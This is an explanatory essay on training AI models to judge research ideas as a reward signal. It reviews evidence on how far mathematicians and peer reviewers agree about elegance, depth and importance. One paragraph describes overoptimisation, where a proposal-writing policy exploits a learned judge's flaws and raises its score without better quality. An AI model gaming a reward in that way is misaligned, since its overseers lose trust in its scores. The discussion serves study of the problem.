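# Can research taste be learned as a reward signal, and whose taste would it encode?

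## What is research taste, and why would anyone train on it?

Research taste is the ability to judge which research questions, ideas or results are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Scientists have long used the word "taste" for a personal leaning. Mitchison (2013), for example, in *A question of taste*, named microscopes, chemistry and the spatial organization of cytoplasm as the tastes behind a career in biology. In machine learning, the word now means something closer to a skill. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defined it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Several groups now train AI models to imitate that skill, and some use those models to reward other models for proposing research.

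In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of choices such a model has to imitate. They rewrote published papers on quantum algorithms as proposals, turning results back into hypotheses, and asked researchers which of two proposals they preferred. One pair included Quantum Hamiltonian Descent, a method that solves optimisation problems by simulating a quantum system, and a proposal for a provably efficient algorithm. One researcher chose Quantum Hamiltonian Descent and another chose the alternative. The proposals don't establish who chose better, but separating the considerations each researcher weighed helps explain why two competent people might disagree.

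### Elegance, depth, importance and tractability

Elegance concerns the method used to show something. *Carlos Asensio and the dawn of molecular microbial ecology*, an essay on a biochemist who wanted experiments to be elegant, contrasts the simple experiment behind the discovery of microcins (antibacterial substances that bacteria make) with later attempts to purify them by brute force. The molecules were the same, so only the method differed. Fan and colleagues score parsimony, which is closely related to elegance, from 0 to 3. A method with many layers, assumptions and special cases gets 0, and one where a single idea replaces several separate parts gets 3. Counting parts is a poor guide to parsimony. An early version of their AI assessor gave Quantum Hamiltonian Descent a 0 because it had many components. The reference score, which an AI model assigned using later evidence, was 2 because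 the components all serve one mechanism.

Depth is what a piece of work reveals or connects, and work can be deep even if its answer is wrong. In *What is the question?*, Yanai and Lercher quote the physicist Leonard Susskind on Stephen Hawking's 1976 information paradox, the puzzle of what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Susskind called it extremely deep, although Hawking got the answer wrong, because the question started a debate that took twenty-five years to resolve.

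Importance is the work's consequences for other research or for the world. A dull fix to a problem that holds up a whole field can be both important and shallow. Fan and colleagues require evidence of importance from outside the proposal and give the top score to problems described as central in surveys or roadmaps.

Research taste also involves judging tractability, the chance of making progress with the time, skills and equipment at hand. The biologist Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, places problems on two axes, feasibility and interest, where interest means the expected gain in knowledge. He rules out any problem that another beats on both axes. The remaining problems form what economists call a Pareto front, where choosing a more interesting problem means accepting a less feasible one. Which of these problems to choose depends on the person. A new graduate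 student needs an easy problem and a quick success, while somebody starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that will last ten years.

If two researchers can rightly weigh the same qualities differently, no single ranking of projects is correct for both, which is a problem for anyone who wants a training signal. Alon goes further, saying that interest itself is subjective and that scientists do better when they follow their own interests over those of the people around them. Kolter (2024), in *Asking a question*, likewise accepts that the choice of question is deeply personal, while wanting the research itself to be done objectively.

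Definitions also differ in how much of research they cover. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and impact as the total number of citations a paper can expect. Citations are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Writing the proxy into the definition makes taste easy to score, but it also assumes without argument that highly cited work is the work most worth doing.

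### Why the choice becomes a bottleneck

Much of research produces something that can be checked. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and a test suite can check how a program behaves. AI developers train models by rewarding answers that pass such checks. Automated research has moved fast where these checks exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, and used public benchmarks to measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

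Choosing what to work on is a hard-to-verify task because no test, proof checker or experiment can quickly show whether the choice was right. Olah explains that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste in a year. In AI safety the wait can be even longer, because some of the work concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used the judgment of experienced researchers as the ground truth for comparing AI safety proposals.

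Research taste mattered less when people did most of the work of research, since a laboratory could test only a handful of ideas anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how that is changing inside the company. By May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging. Running an experiment there now takes almost no human time, but it still uses computing power, so someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic lists research taste among the advantages that humans hold "for now". *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

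Kanke also measured how much could be gained by choosing experiments well. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Separate AI agents attempted all of them, even those the proposing model had ranked last, and a panel of three AI models judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. More than half of the proposals fell short, so a good selector would save a lot of computing. The experiments the models ranked highest matched the panel's favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better choices than the experiment each model had written down first.

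Researchers still disagree about which part of taste the models lack. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, on eight fixed problems with quick feedback, the best model matched an expert baseline with less than half the experimental computing, so designing experiments for a given, easily checked goal no longer looks like the weakness. Similarly, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also identifies forming questions that matter as the area most in need of improvement.

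*IdeaTaste* (2026) disagrees. It compared agents' ideas with what research communities went on to publish, and found that the agents largely shared the communities' sense of direction but seldom arrived at their concrete approaches. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a consistent result, with agents that ran real experiments without trouble but committed to unpromising approaches too early. The findings conflict partly because of what is being measured, since following a field's direction is easier than finding a better question than the field's own. Either way, the missing step is a judgment under uncertainty that no checker can grade at the time.

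The missing judgment may not matter so much. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it), and that people who only set directions could steer far more work than before, even if models never acquire good taste. This argument is plausible for engineering with fast feedback, but weaker in fields where an experiment takes a year or where nothing will reveal that the question was a poor one.

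### From preferences to a reward

Olah suggests that human beginners write down a list of ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are weaker evidence of an idea's quality than the results of carrying it out, but a beginner can collect far more of them. Training a model on expert judgment also trades quality of evidence for quantity.

Most such training starts from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge says which of two items is better without scoring either. Raw scores are awkward because one reviewer's 7 may be another's 5, and Tong and colleagues add that no objective, universal criterion exists for scoring a single idea. A standard way to turn comparisons back into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a number r and assumes that

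P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 for A raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities the same. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. If 77% of judges prefer A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 0.77/0.23, or about 1.2.

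A table of fitted scores covers only the items that people compared. A learned judge is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts from the text of two new proposals which one people or institutions would prefer. Some learned judges compute an r for each proposal, and others read both together and name a winner. Fan and colleagues use the same logistic curve but build the score difference from weighted criteria, so two researchers can agree on every score and still have different preferences. Suppose A scores one point higher on depth and B scores two points higher on parsimony. For a researcher who gives depth a weight of 1 and parsimony a weight of 0.3, the score difference is 0.4 in favour of A, and the probability of preferring A is 60%. For a researcher with those weights swapped, the probability is 15%.

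A Bradley–Terry model with one score per item cannot represent disagreement within a field. If half the field strongly prefers A and half strongly prefers B, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if everyone were indifferent between the two.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. The model being trained is called the policy, and here it proposes research. A learned judge that supplies the scores is a reward model. AI companies already use this method to make chatbots helpful, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

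Tong and colleagues use their judge, which learned from citation counts, to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With five ideas, the judge makes ten comparisons, and an idea that beats three of its four rivals gets a reward of 0.75. Training then makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Nobody carries out any of the ideas, so everything the policy learns about good research during this stage comes from the judge.

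### Measuring agreement

The judge can only be as consistent as the people behind it. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same verdict, but even this depends on how it is counted. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement with their benchmark's labels when they draw a random researcher's score for each proposal and see which is higher. They get 83% when they use only the 50 of their 92 pairs in which one other researcher scored both proposals. All the pairs were ones where the original judges felt confident and saw a wide gap, so neither figure describes agreement on proposals in general.

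Raw agreement also flatters judges who mostly say no. Take two reviewers who each accept 25% of papers and agree on 69% of them. If both decided by lottery, they would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 of the papers and both reject 0.75 × 0.75, and so agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would give. Here it is 0.065 / 0.375, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pile of 1,000 papers, each reviewer accepts 250 and they share only 95. Had the same 69% come from pairwise comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa would be 0.38. Percentages from different set-ups therefore do not compare directly.

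Kappa in this plain form counts every mismatch equally, which is harsh when verdicts come on a scale. If one reviewer scores four projects 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient reviewer scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they rank the projects identically but never give the same score. Plain kappa is then −0.23, which is worse than chance. Ordinal measures use the order of the scores or give credit for near misses. In this example, a rank correlation is a perfect 1, and a kappa that weights each mismatch by its squared size is 0.71. Ordinal measures are often higher for this reason, and they can be more relevant for training on comparisons. They can also mislead, because reviewers who all spot the hopeless projects will have scores that correlate well even if they disagree about which of the good ones to fund.

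### Agreement, accuracy and reliability

Judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate when their judgments are compared with what happened later, because a research community can share a mistake. One of Olah's exercises is to ask how one's own community has been wrong in the last few years. Judges can also disagree often even when each knows something. Two judges who are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on only 54.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish agreement from accuracy when they object that the benchmark by Baig and colleagues scores models against experts' preferences and leaves out realized outcomes.

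Reliability under optimisation is a separate matter, which arises only once a policy trains against the judge. The judge's accuracy is measured on proposals that people wrote for other reasons, but the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. This can raise the score while quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is weak but scores above every good one. These weak proposals barely lower the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the top scorer out of a thousand proposals will almost certainly be one of them.

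## Do mathematicians agree about which work is elegant or deep?

Mathematics ought to be one of the easier fields in which to find agreement about taste. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, so when one calls a proof elegant and another calls it dull, they are unlikely to be arguing about the facts. Many also believe that they hardly disagree about taste at all. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2020) quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, for whom mathematical beauty was the same in every country and period, and the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who thought that the beauty of a theorem was as objective as its truth and that mathematicians agreed on both.

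*Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) describes two other well-known versions of this view. In 1940 G. H. Hardy listed six marks of a beautiful proof: significance, depth, generality, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. Paul Erdős liked to say that a beautiful proof came straight out of "The Book", in which God keeps the perfect proofs. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler later turned the joke into an anthology, *Proofs from THE BOOK*, partly following Erdős's own suggestions.

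In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao (2007) lists 21 qualities that can make mathematics good and sees no universal agreement about how much each should count. One is good taste, which means choosing a research goal that is interesting in itself and bears on important topics. Beautiful mathematics includes results that are easy to state but hard to prove, while elegant mathematics gets a difficult result with little effort. The list also includes rigour, depth, usefulness, exposition and public relations. Tao regards all the qualities except rigour as somewhat subjective, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out.

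### What the words mean

Mathematicians may distinguish fewer than twenty-one qualities. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it on a five-point scale. They used factor analysis to group words whose ratings rose and fell together, and found four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group contained words such as "careless" and "crude", which hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof.

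"Deep" had a loading of 0.71 on the aesthetics dimension, about the same as "beautiful" (0.69) and "elegant" (0.66). A loading works like a correlation between a word and a dimension. Mathematicians' usage therefore separates elegance from depth less clearly than definitions might. The two words do differ on intricacy, where "deep" leans slightly towards difficult proofs (0.25) and "elegant" slightly away from them (−0.28). "Important" was not among the 80 adjectives. The closest words were "useful" and "applicable", which fell under utility, and "fruitful", which loaded about equally on utility and aesthetics.

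The study found almost no link between beauty and simplicity, although Hardy wanted economy and Michael Atiyah called elegance more or less a synonym for simplicity. "Simple" correlated at 0.15 with "elegant" and at 0.08 with "beautiful", the latter too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, "beautiful" and "elegant" correlated at 0.75. Inglis and Aberdein suspect that mathematicians link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, so the beautiful proofs they can think of tend to be simple. The data gave slightly more support to Rota (1997), who argued in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* that people who call a proof beautiful really mean that it enlightens them. "Enlightening" correlated with "beautiful" at 0.57, which is substantial, but several other words correlated more strongly.

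Since each mathematician rated a different proof, the study can't show whether two of them would agree about the same proof. Some of the correlations may also reflect enthusiasm, because people who like a proof will probably rate it higher on every positive word.

### Ratings of a single proof

A follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), gave 112 mathematicians the same proof to rate. It came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, whose editors call this proof "simply the best". It proves the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which says that for any finite set of points in the plane that do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

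The proof starts with every line that passes through at least two of the points, and pairs each line with every point not on it. There are only finitely many such pairs, so one of them, a point P and a line L, has the smallest distance between point and line. L contains exactly two of the points. If it contained a third, at least two of the three would lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from P to L (one of them may be at the foot itself). The one nearer the foot would then be closer to the line through P and the farther one than P is to L, which is impossible because P and L are the closest pair. For example, if P is 3 units above the foot and the two points are 1 and 4 units from the foot along L, the nearer point is only 1.8 units from the line joining P to the farther one.

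The mathematicians rated the proof on 20 adjectives, four of which ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") made up an aesthetic score from 4 to 20. The score was below the midpoint of 12 for 60.4% of the mathematicians and above it for only 31.5%, even though a proof from The Book should be a strong candidate for a high score. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because mathematicians who rated the proof low on one of the four adjectives tended to rate it low on the others.

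A cluster analysis sorted the mathematicians into three groups by how similar their scores were. The largest, with 51 members, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and not at all intricate. A group of 25 agreed that it was useful and not intricate but gave it low marks for aesthetics and precision. The remaining 36 gave it low marks on everything, especially aesthetics. Neither career stage nor whether someone worked in pure or applied mathematics predicted their group.

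The choice of words may have lowered the scores, since the list included neither "elegant" nor "beautiful", and someone could find this short argument elegant without finding it profound. But the word choice would not explain the spread in scores, because everyone rated the same words.

Few mathematicians object when a prize committee calls someone's work profound, which is odd if they privately disagree this much. In a 2020 experiment, Inglis and Aberdein tested one possible reason, that mathematicians adjust their opinions to match those of their peers. They showed the Sylvester–Gallai proof to a new sample and analysed ratings from 194 people, about half of whom were told that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians gave it an average aesthetic score of 12.69 with the source and 10.55 without, so the citation moved the average from below the midpoint of the scale to above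 it. Among applied mathematicians and statisticians, the averages were 10.43 and 10.81, a difference well within the noise. Ratings of intricacy, utility and precision did not change for either group, which suggests that the citation did not simply improve people's overall opinion of the proof.

The evidence for social influence is weaker than those averages make it look. The citation had no reliable effect across the whole sample. Inglis and Aberdein attribute the split to pure mathematicians' greater familiarity with Erdős's Book, but they base this on informal conversations with colleagues. Even a real effect need not be mere conformity, because a pure mathematician who knows the anthology might reasonably take its editors' opinion as a sign that there is something to admire, and look again. The distinction matters less for anyone collecting training data, because in both cases a rating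 from someone who knows the source will partly measure the source's reputation.

### Choosing between two proofs

Experiments that ask people to choose between two items have found much more agreement. The method, called comparative judgment, uses many such choices to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each item. To measure reliability, researchers split the judges at random into two groups, fit separate scores for each group, and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this many times and average the correlations.

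In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used the method to study explanation. Thirty-eight mathematicians from the University of Auckland and Rutgers University compared nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. For each pair, they chose the proof that better explained why this holds. Reliability was 0.88 in Auckland and 0.91 at Rutgers, using groups of eight, and rose to 0.95 when the researchers combined the samples. The scores from the two universities correlated at 0.91, and those from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.96.

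Presentation made a large difference to the scores of two proofs that gave the same argument, one in a few lines of prose and the other in two columns that spelled out every step. The prose version scored 1.52, the highest of all the proofs, and the two-column version scored −0.18. A gap of 1.70 means that judges choosing between the two would prefer the prose version about 85% of the time, even though they were instructed to ignore how an audience might receive a proof.

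Much of the high reliability comes from two unusual proofs, a picture of a cube deformed into a box and a computer calculation that found roots very near 1 and 4. Mejía Ramos and colleagues say it is debatable whether either counts as a proof, and the two finished last, with scores of −1.97 and −2.70. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of proofs A and B into the share p of mathematicians who would prefer A. Two mathematicians picked at random will then make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all 36 pairs, the published scores imply that two mathematicians would agree 71% of the time. For the seven proofs other than the picture and the calculation, the figure is 59%, compared with 50% for coin flips.

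Sa and colleagues applied the method to beauty, using 20 equations, with short descriptions, from a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and colleagues. 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates each made 20 choices. Reliability, using groups of twelve, was 0.72 for both sets of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85, and the British mathematicians' and undergraduates' scores at 0.78. These correlations are higher than the reliabilities partly because they compare whole groups instead of halves, and averaging more people removes more noise.

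All three groups ranked Euler's identity first (1 + e^(iπ) = 0, which links five basic constants), and both groups of mathematicians ranked the second Bianchi identity, from the geometry of curved spaces, last. The groups ranked some of the other equations very differently. The equation stating that e^x is its own derivative came fifth in Britain and sixteenth in China. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which connects the curvature of a surface to its overall shape, came ninth among British mathematicians and eighteenth among undergraduates, many of whom may not have encountered it.

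Shorter equations also scored higher. Ten extra characters lowered an equation's score among British mathematicians by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This doesn't really contradict the earlier finding about beauty and simplicity, because the length of an equation has little to do with whether a proof is simple.

In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Reliability was slightly lower, at 0.64. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes scored highest, at 1.13, and an algebraic proof of an inequality scored lowest, at −0.83. These scores imply that mathematicians would choose the inequality proof over Euclid's about 12% of the time, and that two mathematicians picked at random would agree on about 58% of the 28 pairs, a kappa of 0.17. Actual agreement may be even lower, because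 scores fitted to a small number of choices tend to exaggerate the gaps between items.

A reliability of 0.64 and an agreement of 58% can both be true because reliability describes groups. Averaging the judgments of fifteen mathematicians cancels most of their individual differences and leaves what they share, even if they share only a little. The same pattern appears in an experiment from *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, in which Johnson and Steinerberger (2017) asked people recruited online how similar four elementary mathematical arguments felt to four landscape paintings. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the pooled ratings are, was 0.93 out of a possible 1. But Inglis and Aberdein note of a fuller account of this work that at most 37% of people ranked the same artwork as closest to a given argument, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

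### Do mathematicians share a ranking but not a standard?

Sa and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier ones by suggesting that mathematicians may agree about which proofs are more beautiful but disagree about how beautiful a proof must be to earn a high mark. Many of those who marked down the Sylvester–Gallai proof might still have chosen it over most others. In support, Sa and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues in which students sorted 64 equations into nine piles of fixed sizes, so no student could be stricter or more lenient than another. Mathematics students agreed with each other more than other students did.

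This is probably part of the answer. But strictness alone doesn't explain the 25 mathematicians who found the Sylvester–Gallai proof useful and unattractive, since a strict rater would have marked down its usefulness too. The figures of 58% and 59% from the comparisons also show a lot of disagreement between individuals. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments with a single proof report how widely individuals differ, while the experiments with comparisons report how well group averages match. Both results can be true of the same people. Correlating rankings requires more than one proof, so the earlier experiments could not have detected a shared ranking if there was one.

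The items also differ in ways that make agreement easier or harder to find. Several of the equations are famous. Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to equations they knew, but Sa and colleagues did not measure familiarity. British and Chinese mathematicians may therefore agree partly because they have all heard that Euler's identity is beautiful. This would also explain why the undergraduates agree with them. The number of mathematicians' names in an equation's description did not predict its score, but that is a weak test of fame.

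The nine proofs of one theorem avoid part of this problem, because the theorem's fame cannot favour one proof over another. But every judge understood the algebra completely. Mejía Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs were extremely simple, and agreement might well be lower for complex or specialised ones, where judges differ in how much they follow. Sa and colleagues' eight proofs come closest to a fair test of the reconciliation, and reliability there was the lowest among the comparison studies. An experiment in which the same mathematicians both rate and compare the same proofs would settle the matter. Sa and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods directly.

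Some of the disagreement between mathematicians arises because each of them rates the same work inconsistently. Sa and colleagues report that in the study by Zeki and colleagues, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations from −5 to 5, then rated them again two or three weeks later in a brain scanner, using only ugly, neutral or beautiful. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61, and the ratings of some equations changed considerably. The coarser scale and the strange setting probably lowered the correlation, so it is only a rough guide. Still, if two mathematicians had exactly the same taste and were each this inconsistent, their ratings would correlate at only about 0.61.

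People may be even worse at explaining their taste. In a doctoral thesis, Sa concluded that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them so. Inglis and Aberdein had already warned against relying on stated reasons, citing an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People missed about three-quarters of these swaps and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This favours training on experts' choices rather than on the criteria they say they use.

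### Depth and importance

Very little of this work measures depth, and none of it measures importance. "Deep" appears as one of 80 adjectives, and "profound" contributes a quarter of the aesthetic score for the Sylvester–Gallai proof. Every item was finished mathematics, much of it celebrated, whereas research taste concerns work whose outcome nobody knows yet. Comparing nine proofs of one theorem resembles choosing a method for a problem already picked, which is a different task from choosing between two problems.

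Tao's essay suggests why depth is harder to test. Tao thinks good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, so its quality becomes clearer with time. To judge new work, a mathematician has to rely on what Tao calls an "undefinable sense" that it belongs to a larger puzzle. Inglis and Aberdein object that students, who have seen little mathematics develop, can already appreciate the beauty of some arguments. The objection works for beauty, since the undergraduates ranked equations much as professionals did, but it does not show that a student could tell which of two new results will open up a field.

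Some philosophers think that beauty and depth are closely connected. In *Reflecting on beauty*, Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024) argue that mathematics is beautiful to the extent that it reflects the rest of the mathematical world, for instance by linking areas that seemed unrelated. They cite the physicist Steven Weinberg, who compared a physicist's sense of beauty to a horse trainer's. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is giving an opinion about whether it will win. If Jevtić and colleagues are right, a sense of beauty could help mathematicians decide what to work on. But connections across mathematics take time to see, and Sa and colleagues told unsure participants to go with their instinct.

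Mathematicians value depth highly. By 2014, nine of the eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had called the winner or the work deep. None of these experiments had mathematicians compare two results for depth or two open problems for promise, or give their opinion of proofs found by AI.

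## Do scientists agree about which work is important?

Peer review provides far more evidence about agreement than the experiments with mathematicians, and it is closer to research taste. Journal reviewers judge whether finished work is worth publishing, and grant reviewers judge proposals before the research is done.

### Journals and grants

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, of how closely reviewers of the same manuscript agreed. The average kappa was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). This is about the level of agreement in the earlier example, where two reviewers each accept 250 of 1,000 papers but only 95 of the same ones.

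The kappa comes from only 26 of the 70 coefficients in the analysis. The other 44 were correlations, most of them intraclass correlations, which measure the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts. The average was 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation came from reviewers giving the same manuscript different scores.

Even these averages are probably too high. Larger studies found less agreement, with the expected coefficient falling from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to be published only when they find high agreement. Studies that described their rating scale also found less agreement than studies that didn't. Together, study size and whether the scale was described accounted for 87% of the variation between studies that reported correlations. Neither the field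 nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference, but only three coefficients came from reviews that hid the names, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect of hiding them.

Grant reviewers agree about as little. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found an intraclass correlation of 0.26. Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k reviews has reliability

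kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The fund obtained an average of 2.82 reviews per proposal, and combining them raises the figure from 0.26 for a single review to about 0.50. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, gives similar figures for single reviews (0.19 to 0.23) but also describes two studies that found higher agreement.

The largest of these grant studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29 for single reviews. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they use three to five.

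Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although they had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may have received the most complex applications. Either way, anyone collecting judgments to train a model should not assume that more specialised judges will be more consistent.

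### Two committees, the same papers

Agreement between single reviewers does not show how often a different committee would reach a different decision, because decisions pool several reviews and a discussion. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this twice. In 2014, program chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they revisited in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, and the reviewers did not know that another committee had the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report this second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

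| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A second committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If both committees had picked papers at random in 2021, the second would have rejected 77% of the papers the first accepted. The kappas are about twice the average for journal reviewers, as expected when each decision combines several opinions. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement because they include 118 papers that were counted as rejected by both committees after authors saw their reviews and withdrew them. The committees disagreed on 27% of the rest.

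Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, which is not a difference in taste. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. About a third of the time, even co-authors, who know their work equally well, disagreed over which of their joint papers was better.

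Differences in strictness may explain some of the disagreement between mathematicians, but the reviewers here disagree mainly because they rank the work differently. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts. About 46% came from reviewers' shared view of each paper, 9% from some reviewers being stricter than others, and 46% from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. In the Norwegian data, correcting every reviewer's scores for strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

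### Has agreement fallen since?

Nobody has published a similar experiment on a recent large conference. But ICLR, another machine-learning conference, makes its reviews public, and researchers have used them to simulate a second committee. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, find that agreement fell every year from 2023 to 2027, with the estimated correlation between two readings of the same paper dropping from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a second round of reviewing would have accepted 56% of the papers accepted in the first round in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% under random selection.

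The two results are compatible because Huang used final scores, which reviewers can change after reading each other's reviews and the authors' replies, while Arbuzov and colleagues used scores from before that discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the final scores. At ICLR 2025, discussion raised the correlation between two reviews of the same paper from 0.15 to 0.33. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it raised the correlation between two committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586. Discussion seems to bring reviewers closer to each other but not much closer to what another committee would say, so final scores overstate how much a field agrees.

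The early decline came from papers receiving more similar average ratings, not from reviewers becoming more erratic. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The raw intraclass correlation, which is the variance between papers divided by the total, therefore fell from 0.24 to 0.19. Fewer papers stood out as clear accepts, so ordinary disagreement among reviewers was more likely to change how papers ranked. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores. The sharper fall in 2027 came mostly from the conference using fewer reviews per paper and a four-level rating scale instead of a six-level one.

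### Soundness, novelty and significance

It is plausible that reviewers agree about whether work is sound and disagree only about whether it matters, but hardly anyone has measured this. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS in 2014, where two committees reviewed the same papers. Reviewers gave each paper an overall quality score from 1 to 10 and separately said whether it could have a major impact. The committees' average quality scores correlated at 0.55, but their impact scores at only 0.27. Even reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated better, at 0.39, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers.

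These figures suggest that importance is harder to agree on than overall quality. However, the impact question offered only two answers, which discards information and lowers the correlation. If reviewers seldom chose "major impact", this could account for much of the gap. The instructions also told reviewers to consider technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance in their quality score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers sometimes disagree because they weigh these criteria differently, and recommend scoring each one separately.

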